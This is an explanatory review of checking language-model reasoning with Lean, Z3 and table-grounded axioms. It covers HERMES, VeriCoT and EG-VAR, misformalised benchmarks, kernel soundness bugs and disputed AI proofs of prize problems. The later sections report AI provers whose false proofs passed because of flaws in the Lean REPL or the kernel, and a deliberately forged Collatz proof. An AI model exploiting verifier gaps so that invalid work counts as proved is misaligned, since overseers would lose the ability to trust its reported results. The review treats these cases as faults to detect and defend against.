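
Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, run the Lean check while the model is still working on the problem. HERMES gives the reasoning model a tool that verifies one mathematical step, with instructions to use it on every critical step. When the model calls the tool, its writing pauses and the check goes through these stages:

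1. The system retrieves the three most relevant steps that it has already proved for this problem and adds them to the context as possible hypotheses.
2. A translator writes the step as a Lean theorem with the proof left open, and Lean compiles it.
3. A model translates the Lean theorem back into ordinary language, and the system compares the result with the original step. If the meanings differ, the translator tries again, up to four times.
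4. A prover searches for a proof of the theorem and a proof of its negation in parallel, with up to four attempts at each.
5. The reasoning model receives one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect, or verification failure.

Back-translation would probably catch a translator that dropped "x is positive", because the back-translated sentence would lack the condition, though this depends on a model noticing the difference. Ospanov and colleagues also had samples of formalised steps compared with the originals by people, who judged the translation faithful for 86% of steps on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME 2025.

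HERMES is likely to return "incorrect" for the step "x² = 9, so x = 3", because the counterexample x = −3 makes the negation easy to prove. The model can then revise the step before building on it. After a verification failure, the model has to decide for itself whether to continue, check its own work or try another approach.

The table compares HERMES, which produces one solution per problem, with two methods that choose among five finished solutions. Skywork is a model that scores whole solutions, and "Safe, updated" is Safe with the same newer translator and prover as HERMES. HARDMath2 contains applied mathematics problems written by students in a graduate class. All figures are percentages.

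| Model | Benchmark | One solution | Skywork, best of five | Safe, updated, best of five | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 84.8 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| | CollegeMath | 69.1 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| | HARDMath2 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini | MATH-500 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
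| | CollegeMath | 75.2 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 78.9 |
| | HARDMath2 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 25.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MATH-500 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| | CollegeMath | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| | HARDMath2 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 33.6 |

HERMES improves on a single plain solution by about 8 percentage points on average. Ospanov and colleagues report 23%, which is the average of the relative gains and counts a rise from 50% to 70% as 40%. HERMES leads Skywork by about 3 points on average and the updated Safe by slightly more.

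AIME is so small that scores vary a lot between runs. Over five runs, o3-mini averaged 71.3% without HERMES and 84.0% with it, a gain of about 13 points, compared with 23 in the table. DeepSeek-V3.2's gain, from 49.3% to 74.7%, was more consistent with the table. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with Skywork (30.7%) than with HERMES (28.0%).

The ablations suggest that the proofs themselves matter. With the full HERMES system, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 97.4% on MATH-500 and 66.7% on AIME. When Ospanov and colleagues replaced the prover model with Lean's built-in solvers, the scores fell to 93.0% and 50.0%. Plain chain of thought averaged 95.6% and 48.0%, so HERMES gave little or no benefit without a strong prover, even though the model could still pause and submit steps. Removing the store of proved steps lowered the scores less, to 97.0% and 60.0%, and the drop on AIME amounts to two problems.

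Translation matters even more. On HARDMath2, with four attempts at each translation and each proof, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 30.3% of the problems. With a single translation attempt, it solved between 15.2% and 16.6%, regardless of the number of proof attempts. With plain chain of thought, it solved about 23%, judging from the paper's counts of right answers by topic. Checking with only one translation attempt was therefore worse than not checking, perhaps because the model kept receiving failure messages about sound steps and changed course or ran out of tokens. Allowing more than four translation attempts brought only small gains.

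### Checking afterwards or along the way

Safe can only choose among existing solutions. For GPT-4o on MATH-500, all five solutions were wrong on 12.2% of problems. On another 7.4%, at least one solution was correct, but Safe chose a wrong one. HERMES can save a solution by catching an error before later steps depend on it, but it can also lead a model away from a correct solution.

The approaches can also work together. Ospanov and colleagues sampled five HERMES solutions and used Skywork to choose among them, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 70.0% to 80.0% on AIME and Qwen3-8B from 30.0% to 43.3%.

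Step-by-step checking takes many model calls because every attempt at a translation or proof requires one. In Safe, a step took an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts, and Liu and colleagues put the total at four to eight times the calls that a process reward model makes. The lower end assumes a limit of eight proof attempts, which reduced the average to 2.67 and still proved over 80% of statements. The two averages for proof attempts are hard to reconcile if the prover stops at its first success, because fewer than 20% of statements would get past the eighth attempt, and eight more attempts on each would add at most 1.6 to the average. The program may have launched attempts in batches instead.

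FormalStep has about 87 steps per problem across the sampled solutions, so Safe's averages imply roughly 500 to 700 model calls per problem. HERMES makes fewer checks. DeepSeek-V3.2 called its tool 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME. HERMES allows up to four attempts each at translation, proof and refutation, so the AIME average implies at most about 125 attempts per problem, plus back-translations.

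Ospanov and colleagues also give a formula for the compute required. Generating a solution of N tokens takes compute on the order of N², because the work for each new token grows with the length of the text before it. If the system makes T checks with K attempts each, and a translation and a proof take n_f and n_p tokens, the checks add compute on the order of K × T × (n_f² + n_p²). Checking only the critical steps saves much of this compute because it lowers T.

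HERMES used about as many reasoning tokens as one plain solution, and four to six times fewer than methods that choose among five solutions. Its total computation, including the translator and prover, was also close to that of a plain solution. Much of the saving comes from writing one solution instead of five. The translator and prover are small models, with 8 billion parameters each, so they add little computation compared with a large reasoning model.

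The extra samples can still be worthwhile for a weak model. With Qwen3-8B on the same test, the updated Safe and a scoring model called ArmoRM both scored above 92% and outperformed HERMES once they had 20 or more solutions to choose from, but they used about 28 times as many tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.1, neither matched HERMES even with 60 solutions.

Checking steps in Lean also adds waiting time. Safe starts from finished solutions, so it can check all their steps at once, but HERMES has to finish each check before the model continues. A single Lean run can take up to 60 seconds before it times out.

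HERMES's prover found proofs for 87% of the formalised steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME, while Safe reached a definite verdict for 81.2% of steps on FormalStep. Counting refutations would raise HERMES's share of definite verdicts. But its figures cover only steps that the model chose to submit and the system managed to translate, so the share of all its reasoning that gets a verdict is smaller. Both systems leave more steps undecided in areas that Mathlib covers less. Mathlib has more than 56,000 declarations in algebra and about 5,800 in geometry, and in a sample of 50 MATH-500 steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute, 16 were in geometry.

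## Can steps be checked outside mathematics?

A Lean theorem about prime numbers can use Mathlib's definition of "prime", and a mathematics problem usually states everything its solution needs. Arguments about law, medicine and everyday life often leave some of what they need unstated. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A benefits document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

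The answer yes, which most readers would give at once, relies on the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth. This premise appears in neither the question nor the document, and without it a solver can't connect a birth year to an age.

Ordinary words can also be hard to translate into logic because their boundaries are unclear. A student who spends term time in another city may or may not "live with" her parents, and a court might have to decide. In a formula, LivesWith is only a label that is true or false of two people, and a solver would treat it the same way if it were named R. Medical premises are often uncertain because they hold for most patients or rest on early evidence. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", has no built-in way to express "usually".

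### Solvers that replace the reasoning

Two systems apply solvers to problems in ordinary language, but neither checks a chain of thought. In *Logic-LM* (2023), by Pan, Albalak and colleagues, a language model translates the whole problem and the question into a symbolic language. A deterministic solver works out the answer, and a model or a set of rules turns the result back into words. *LINC* (2023), by Olausson, Gu and colleagues, uses a theorem prover for first-order logic as its solver. LINC beat ordinary prompting in nearly every setting tested, and its mistakes differed greatly in type and frequency from those of chain-of-thought prompting.

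The solver does the reasoning, so the model makes no deductions that could be wrong. Pan and colleagues note that the result can be trusted only if the translation is correct. The approach also doesn't help someone check an explanation that a model has already written. On Charlie's question, a solver given only the stated facts and the benefits rule could not reach an answer, because the premise about ages would be missing.

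### VeriCoT: supplying the missing premises

VeriCoT checks the written steps and looks for the premises they leave out. A model first splits the reasoning into steps, and the system keeps a growing list of statements that it has accepted so far. Each new step goes through this procedure:

1. A model translates the step into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can. If a word is missing, the model declares a new term and tries again, up to three times. If translation still fails, the verdict is *untranslatable*.
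2. Z3 tests whether the accepted statements rule the formula out. If they do, the verdict is *contradiction*.
3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the accepted statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither follows nor conflicts, a model proposes extra premises in plain language, taken from the question, the document or common sense. The system translates them, discards any that conflict with the accepted statements, and runs Z3 again with the rest. If the formula still doesn't follow, the verdict is *ungrounded*.

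The whole trace passes only if every step passes. Charlie's case goes like this:

| Step | Formula, simplified | Premise the model adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, LivesWith(Charlie, Bob), Parent(Bob, Charlie) | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | For every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | Common sense |
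| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | Age ≤ 18 and living with a parent imply Qualifies | Age < 21 and living with a parent imply Qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Qualifies(Charlie) | None | |

The third step follows from the rule in the document because it is narrower than the rule. The last step follows from the three before it.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step were changed to "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023", but it wouldn't with the premise in the table. That premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so a 12-year-old satisfies both statements. Z3 would find neither a contradiction nor a proof, and the model would then look for a premise to support the step. To get a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, such as "someone born in 2005 is 17 or 18 during 2023". The model could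 even propose "Charlie is at most 15" itself as a premise. Z3 would accept it because it doesn't conflict with anything on the list, and the step would pass.

For this reason, VeriCoT can also use a model to judge the premises. The model checks whether the document supports the premises drawn from it and whether commonsense premises are acceptable in context. This check is optional in the algorithm, and none of its three error verdicts means that a premise was rejected.

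### How well does a pass predict a right answer?

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on three datasets. ProofWriter consists of small artificial sets of facts and rules, with rules such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit". For some of its questions, anything the rules cannot prove counts as false, but Z3 doesn't make that assumption. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts as context. LegalBench-SARA tests reasoning about US tax statutes.

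In the table, the last column follows from the others by arithmetic. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

| Dataset | Questions | Traces that passed | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, passed traces | Right answers, failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| LegalBench-SARA | 367 | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

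Feng and colleagues' claim that a pass strongly predicts a right answer holds on ProofWriter, where passed traces were right 33 percentage points more often than failed ones, but the evidence is weak on the other two datasets. Only about 86 BioASQ traces passed, and the gap between 84.3% and 81.4% accuracy amounts to two or three answers. On the tax questions, the gap is about four answers. In both fields, a failed check is almost no evidence that the answer is wrong, since around four in five failed traces reached the right one.

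The premise search accounts for most of the passes. When Feng and colleagues switched it off, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on the tax questions. Two other formal checkers also passed far fewer traces than VeriCoT, but on the tax questions the traces they passed more often had correct answers (92.0% and 94.1%, against 87.0%). Looser premises let more traces pass, including some with wrong answers.

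### What a pass means when a model supplied the premises

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a VeriCoT pass means only that every step follows if the listed premises are true and the formulas mean the same as the original sentences.

The two conditions may fail often. The judge model rated 93.5% of the document premises on the tax questions as supported by the document, and it accepted 83.9% of the commonsense ones. If those rates applied to each premise independently, a trace with five document premises and two commonsense ones would have all seven acceptable only about half the time. Models produced both the premises and the judgments, so the rates themselves may be inaccurate.

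One of the tax traces shows that a step can pass when its premise merely restates it. The step was that section 3306(c)(1) of the tax code covers all agricultural labour. The model supported it with a premise it labelled common sense, that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. But the scope of a tax provision is a legal question that common sense can't answer.

Even so, the list of premises helps readers. A lawyer who sees "commonsense: the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour" knows which claim to look up, whereas the original paragraph mixed that claim in with everything else.

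### What changes when the model revises

After a failed check, Feng and colleagues gave the model the steps, the added premises, the formulas and the errors, and asked it to revise its reasoning. The table gives percentages before and after revision for the version without the judge.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers, passed traces | Right answers, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.1 | 94.1 → 90.1 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
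| BioASQ | 25.3 → 33.4 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 81.4 → 82.0 |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2 → 25.2 | 87.0 → 85.5 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, while overall accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. Adding the judge's opinions to the feedback made little difference. Revision mostly produced reasoning that the checker could accept. The paper's three examples, one for each verdict, show that this can happen in different ways.

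In one ProofWriter example, a step claimed that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT marked the step as ungrounded, and the model removed the extra claim, which the argument didn't need. The claim was false, since the facts also include "The rabbit eats the dog", so removing it improved the step. The verdict should arguably have been a contradiction, but the fact about the rabbit wasn't on the list of accepted statements, so Z3 couldn't detect the conflict.

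On the tax question, the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT could not translate a statement of possibility into its logic, so the model deleted the sentence, and the trace passed. A careful legal reader might have wanted to keep that caveat.

The BioASQ question was whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The trace included the claim that the pores pass only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), followed by the conclusion that they let large drug molecules through. With the added premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, Z3 found a contradiction. The revised trace relied on Cx43, a type of connexin that the source describes as permeable to large molecules, and it passed.

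But the revised trace still contains the conflict. Its premises include the 1,000-dalton limit for every connexin hemichannel, the statement that Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels, and the statement that every large molecule can pass through them and weighs more than 1,000 daltons. The last step also claims that a Cx43 channel exists. Together, these formulas imply that there are no large molecules. Z3 finds no contradiction because no formula in the revised trace states that a large molecule exists. The conflict comes from the source passages, one of which gives a size limit while another reports newer evidence that larger molecules get through.

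### Using the verdicts for training

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They collected about 1,200 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had passed both Z3 and the judge. They then compared training on these with training on randomly chosen Claude traces. Training on the verified traces gave 79.7% accuracy on BioASQ, against 78.5% for the random ones, a difference of about four questions. On ProofWriter, the figures were 51.1% and 47.3%.

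They then built about 900 pairs of traces, each with one trace that passed and one that failed on the same question, and trained the model to prefer the one that passed. The pass rate rose by about four points on both datasets, but accuracy changed by less than one point. The published version of the paper adds reinforcement learning runs, which the results table lists as only four steps long. With a reward for correct answers alone, the model scored 58.5% on ProofWriter and 76.2% on BioASQ. Adding VeriCoT's verdict to the reward raised these scores only to 59.5% and 77.6%, and the untrained model had already scored 77.4% on BioASQ. A model trained this way also learns from any bad premises that the premise judge accepts.

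### EG-VAR: no premises without a source

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) deals with missing premises by preventing the answering model from adding any. Its system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables of data. A program runs a fixed set of queries on the table and records the query, the source and the result in what Ren calls an attestation. The program then writes the result into a Lean file as an axiom. The model has to prove its answer from these axioms and can't add its own. If Lean accepts no proof within a limited number of attempts, the system gives no answer.

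One of Ren's questions asks which crater in a table has the largest diameter. A query finds that the largest value in the diameter column is 78, in a row whose name cell contains "cleopatra". So far this is a fact about cells, and the question is about craters. A rule that Ren calls a lift makes the connection:

```lean
axiom craters_lift :
  Evidence Verified (MaxCell col c r v) →
  Evidence Verified (CellAt r "name" name) →
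  Evidence Verified (ArgmaxWhere col c name v)
```

In this simplified version, the lift takes evidence that row r has the largest value v in a column (under a filter c) and evidence that the row's name cell contains a given name. It returns evidence that the thing with that name has the largest value. The lift is an axiom, so Lean doesn't check it. This axiom rests on someone's decision that the name column identifies the craters in this table.

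Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts for each table, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but edited no individual entry. A single table of country populations needed 63 lifts. The work is worthwhile only if many questions use the same table, which is Ren's argument for writing the lifts in advance.

Ren proves that each tool result used in a verified answer matches a recorded run of the tool, and that every other axiom comes from Lean's core, the fixed library or the lifts. The proof assumes that the Python program that writes the axioms works correctly, and it doesn't cover whether the formal goal matches the question or whether the lifts are right.

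The system also represents uncertainty by sorting evidence into four grades, from verified down to speculative. A conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. But the experiments report only verified answers and abstentions, so they don't test the lower grades.

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions, each about a different table in the TableBench benchmark. Given a formal goal prepared in advance for each question, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same tools but no Lean, answered 114 correctly. The comparison favours EG-VAR because the prepared goal settles how to read the question. For example, one question asked "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The goal specified the date column, but Claude gave the time of day, which counted as an error.

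In realistic use, a model has to write the goal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing so, EG-VAR matched the reference answer on 101 questions, gave a verified answer that differed from it on 11, and gave no answer on 8. It matched the reference less often than the same model with tools alone, and disagreed with it more often. Ren attributes five of the 11 disagreements to ambiguous questions, two to mistakes in the benchmark and four to bad translation. One of those four questions was about the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. The model left "top five" out of the goal, and Lean verified the average for the whole industry.

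Ren also reports a lower rate of translation errors for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, 1.7% instead of 3.3%. However, Opus was run only on nine questions where Sonnet had failed, so the comparison leaves out any questions where Sonnet succeeded and Opus would have failed.

EG-VAR did better than the plain model when a table conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In one test, Ren changed Egypt's population to 12, left Yemen's at about 25 million, and asked which country had more people. Sonnet looked up both numbers and still answered Egypt in all three runs, while EG-VAR answered Yemen. In two sets of 20 such questions, Sonnet with tools followed the table 16 and 18 times, and EG-VAR followed it every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also followed the table every time with tools but without Lean.

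Egypt does have more people than Yemen, so in this test EG-VAR verified a false answer and rejected the true one. A verified answer from EG-VAR is a claim about what the table contains. That would suit an auditor of company accounts, but it's less helpful to someone who doesn't know that the table has a typing error.

All of these tests used single tables, and 88% of the questions needed only one tool result. Ren suggests extending the method to databases and knowledge graphs, where the data already has a formal structure. A statute or a medical abstract has no columns to query, so checking a step against one would first require interpreting its sentences, which VeriCoT leaves to a model.

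## Does the checked statement say what was meant, and can the checker be trusted?

When Ren's model left "top five" out of a question about oil and gas companies, Lean verified the average for the whole industry. The proof was correct and the software worked as designed. Someone who sees a proof compile still has to trust that the formal statement matches the question and that the software accepts only valid proofs. Both kinds of failure have been documented, but wrong statements are much more common than software errors.

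### How a wrong statement gets a proof

Hypotheses that contradict each other are the simplest route:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 1 = 2 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so no n satisfies h, and Nat.not_lt_zero is the library's proof of that. The function absurd takes a proof of a claim and a proof of its negation and returns a proof of anything, here 1 = 2. The same contradiction can arise by accident. If a word problem involves a temperature below zero and the translator declares temperatures as natural numbers, every step that relies on that temperature has a proof, even if the step is false.

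*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a less obvious case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. An early version of one problem, about the smallest period N of a sequence, required that no N′ smaller than N be a period. Lean could immediately prove that N′ was a period, presumably because N′ can be 0 and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence met the condition, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

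Lean's arithmetic conventions cause trouble too:

```lean
example : (2 - 3 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : (1 / 0 : ℝ) = 0 := div_zero 1
```

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type. No natural number equals 2 − 3, and no real number equals 1/0, so the library defines both as 0. This is safe for people who know about it, because the library's theorems include the necessary conditions. For example, the theorem that (a / b) × b = a has b ≠ 0 as a hypothesis.

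Lean's conventions can make a wrong step provable or a correct step refutable once the step is translated. "It was 2 degrees and the temperature fell by 3, so it is now 0 degrees" is wrong, but it has a proof if the temperatures are natural numbers, because Lean then evaluates 2 - 3 as 0. "No number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is right, but Lean can refute it with x = 0, because it defines 1/0 as 0. A system like HERMES, which looks for refutations as well as proofs, could then give a model feedback that marks a correct step as incorrect.

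If a translator leaves out part of the conclusion, the theorem becomes easier to prove. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an inequality problem whose formal version omitted the instruction to determine when equality holds. Leaving out a hypothesis makes the theorem stronger than the original, so it may be false.

A formal statement that omits a hypothesis may still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate missing hypotheses with a linear algebra exercise from ProofNet, a set of university-level problems. Given a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and has the same image under T as all of V. The Lean version omits finite dimension, which they call "required for the theorem to hold". But the theorem holds without it, because every subspace of a vector space has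 a complement, even in infinite dimensions, and a complement of the null space is a suitable U. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise but still true, so even careful auditors can misjudge a formalisation.

### How often it happens, and what catches it

The rates vary widely with the material, from about 3% for Ren's table questions to 14% for the steps HERMES formalised on MATH-500 and 20% for those on AIME 2025.

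Small error rates add up over a long solution. If every call to HERMES's tool produced a formal statement and errors were independent, then with HERMES's error rates and DeepSeek-V3.2's average number of calls, all the statements would be faithful on only about 44% of MATH-500 problems and 10% of AIME problems. Many of the errors may be harmless, but relying on every step of a solution requires a far lower error rate than checking one theorem.

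Even benchmarks, which researchers use as a standard, contain faulty formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a formal certificate, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses can't all hold. The rest are warnings, many of which may be false alarms. The certified findings put the rate of proved defects at roughly 4% of problems, but this is a loose estimate because the versions overlap, so the same faulty problem can count several times. It also leaves out any mistranslation that isn't provably broken. Tests on corrected subsets showed that the defects had raised some provers' reported scores and lowered others.

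Back-translation can expose a missing word, but it is probably much worse at finding the problems with conventions, because a model that reads "a - b" in Lean will write "a minus b", which matches the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers look for these problems. For each subtraction of natural numbers, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the result can't fall below zero, and it reports the subtraction if the proof fails. Similar checks look for possible division by zero and for square roots of possibly negative numbers. None of these checks can detect that "top five" is missing.

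An equivalence test is stricter because a prover has to derive the new statement from a trusted one and vice versa. It allows for different wordings of the same idea. For example, ProofNet's first version defined a "perfect set" as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, and a later version uses Mathlib's own definition. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but Lean requires a proof that they agree.

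Testing whether two statements are logically equivalent requires a trusted statement to compare with, and a step that a model has just written has none. The test can also pass statements that mean different things, because any two theorems that a prover can prove are logically equivalent, even if one is about prime numbers and the other is about triangles. The tester therefore has to limit the prover to proofs that use one statement to derive the other.

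Some errors are already in the original problem, so even a perfect translation would preserve them. A problem in ProverBench, another benchmark, states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 0, y = 1 is a solution with u = 1, so the left side is √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps x and u.

### What the kernel leaves to trust

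The kernel is a small program that checks whatever the tactics produce, so users need to trust only the kernel, provided that the proof reaches it and nobody has added assumptions.

An added assumption can be as plain as the bad rule from the biscuit example:

```lean
axiom even_rule (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n → 4 ∣ n

theorem share : 4 ∣ 14 := even_rule 14 ⟨7, rfl⟩

#print axioms share
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", and ⟨7, rfl⟩ proves that 2 divides 14 because 14 = 2 × 7. Lean accepts the theorem that 14 biscuits divide equally among 4 children. The last line lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, including even_rule. An unfinished proof shows up in the same way, because sorry adds an axiom called sorryAx to the list.

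Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. The axiom propext makes propositions equal when each implies the other, Classical.choice picks an element from any type known to have one, and Quot.sound makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together. Any other axiom that a proof depends on needs an explanation.

Lean's native_decide tactic adds an axiom to the list of those a proof depends on. It proves a claim by compiling a calculation and running it, and the kernel accepts the output without repeating the work, so the proof relies on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function for cutting up text that, at an enormous position, returned an empty string according to its logical definition but the whole string when compiled. Combining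 the two results gave a contradiction, and from it a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the extra axiom was visible in the list. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem within about three hours and for the mismatch within five days.

### Provers that profited from a flaw

A model that searches for proofs makes so many attempts that it can find a gap in the checking that human users would rarely meet. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that worked through the Lean REPL, a tool that lets another program send Lean one tactic at a time. In some cases, the tool did not pass what a tactic had built to Lean's kernel. On the validation problems of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the prover found 12 incorrect proofs that the tool accepted.

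The developers rechecked all the proofs directly in Lean, which rejects the false ones. The fault was in the software around the kernel, and running the kernel on the finished file was enough to expose it. A later version of the tool checks the whole proof term after every tactic, though this has drawbacks.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in which Lean reported success for a theorem that had never passed ordinary kernel verification. They recommend scoring provers with a corrected version of Lean, inspecting the axioms, and restricting tactics such as native_decide. The Lean community's program comparator does much of this by checking the proof against a conservative list of axioms, and it also confirms that the theorem is the one requested.

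### When the kernel itself is wrong

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Carneiro lists three defences: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification of the checker. He considers testing of limited use because soundness bugs, which let the checker accept false theorems, tend to occur in cases the developers never thought of. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its release history, but the current version, Lean 4, is almost a complete rewrite.

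In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found the earlier one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker could exploit it only through malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. A Lean file can contain such code because tactics are programs that run while Lean reads the file. People who used comparator to check potentially dishonest proofs, as recommended, were safe.

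The bug that Ramana Kumar found was more serious. The kernel skipped a check in its handling of certain nested type definitions, so it could accept a proof of False. According to Lean's notes, an attacker could exploit this even against comparator. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, made the check but had an unrelated bug. Kumar used both bugs to build a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. The official kernel never inspected one part of the proof, and an older version of nanoda would accept that part.

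The usual argument for using several checkers is that programs written separately are unlikely to share a bug. The incident is a real objection to this argument, because the same proof got past both Lean and nanoda even though they had different bugs. *Postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, which quotes an account of the incident, concludes that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean one.

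*Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* says that Kumar knew the proof was false and used it to help launch his company, so this wasn't a case of a model fooling its users. It adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Its author is nevertheless betting that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. That is more plausible for a proof with millions of lines, because a reader can't look through it for something odd.

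### Navier–Stokes: the paper and the code

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof that a singularity can form, together with a Lean formalisation. Producing and verifying the Lean version took 17 hours, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*.

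OpenAI claims to have proved the statements that the Clay Institute labels C and D, which concern breakdown and allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's solution uses such a force. The official problem accepts a proof of either statement, though a reader who pictured a fluid with no external force might feel that the proof answers a different question.

The dispute that followed was about the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, appeared on 6 October. The team found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

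If Hansen is right, the theorem is still proved, but the published explanation hasn't been formally checked and could contain a gap that the Lean proof doesn't have. The same can happen to any chain of thought when a prover establishes its conclusion with a different argument. A 100-page model-written proof has many more places where the written and formal arguments could differ.

A later OpenAI result did raise the question of whether the theorem answers the original problem. Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics, and another Clay problem asks for a proof that it exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above the vacuum. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof of existence, which it described as part of the prize problem. After the physicists overseeing the result released the Lean code, the mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity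 Stunt*. The official description of the problem excludes "weak existence", an argument that approximations to the theory have some limit, unless the proof also establishes properties of that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. The kernel can't settle that objection, so someone has to compare the Lean theorem with the wording of the Clay problem. If Woit describes the theorem accurately, the wording supports his objection.

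### The Riemann Hypothesis: checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

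The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement the next day, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof, based on four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before Alpöge's release.

The criterion about the statement was unusually easy to meet, because Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and Alpöge didn't write it. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

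```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

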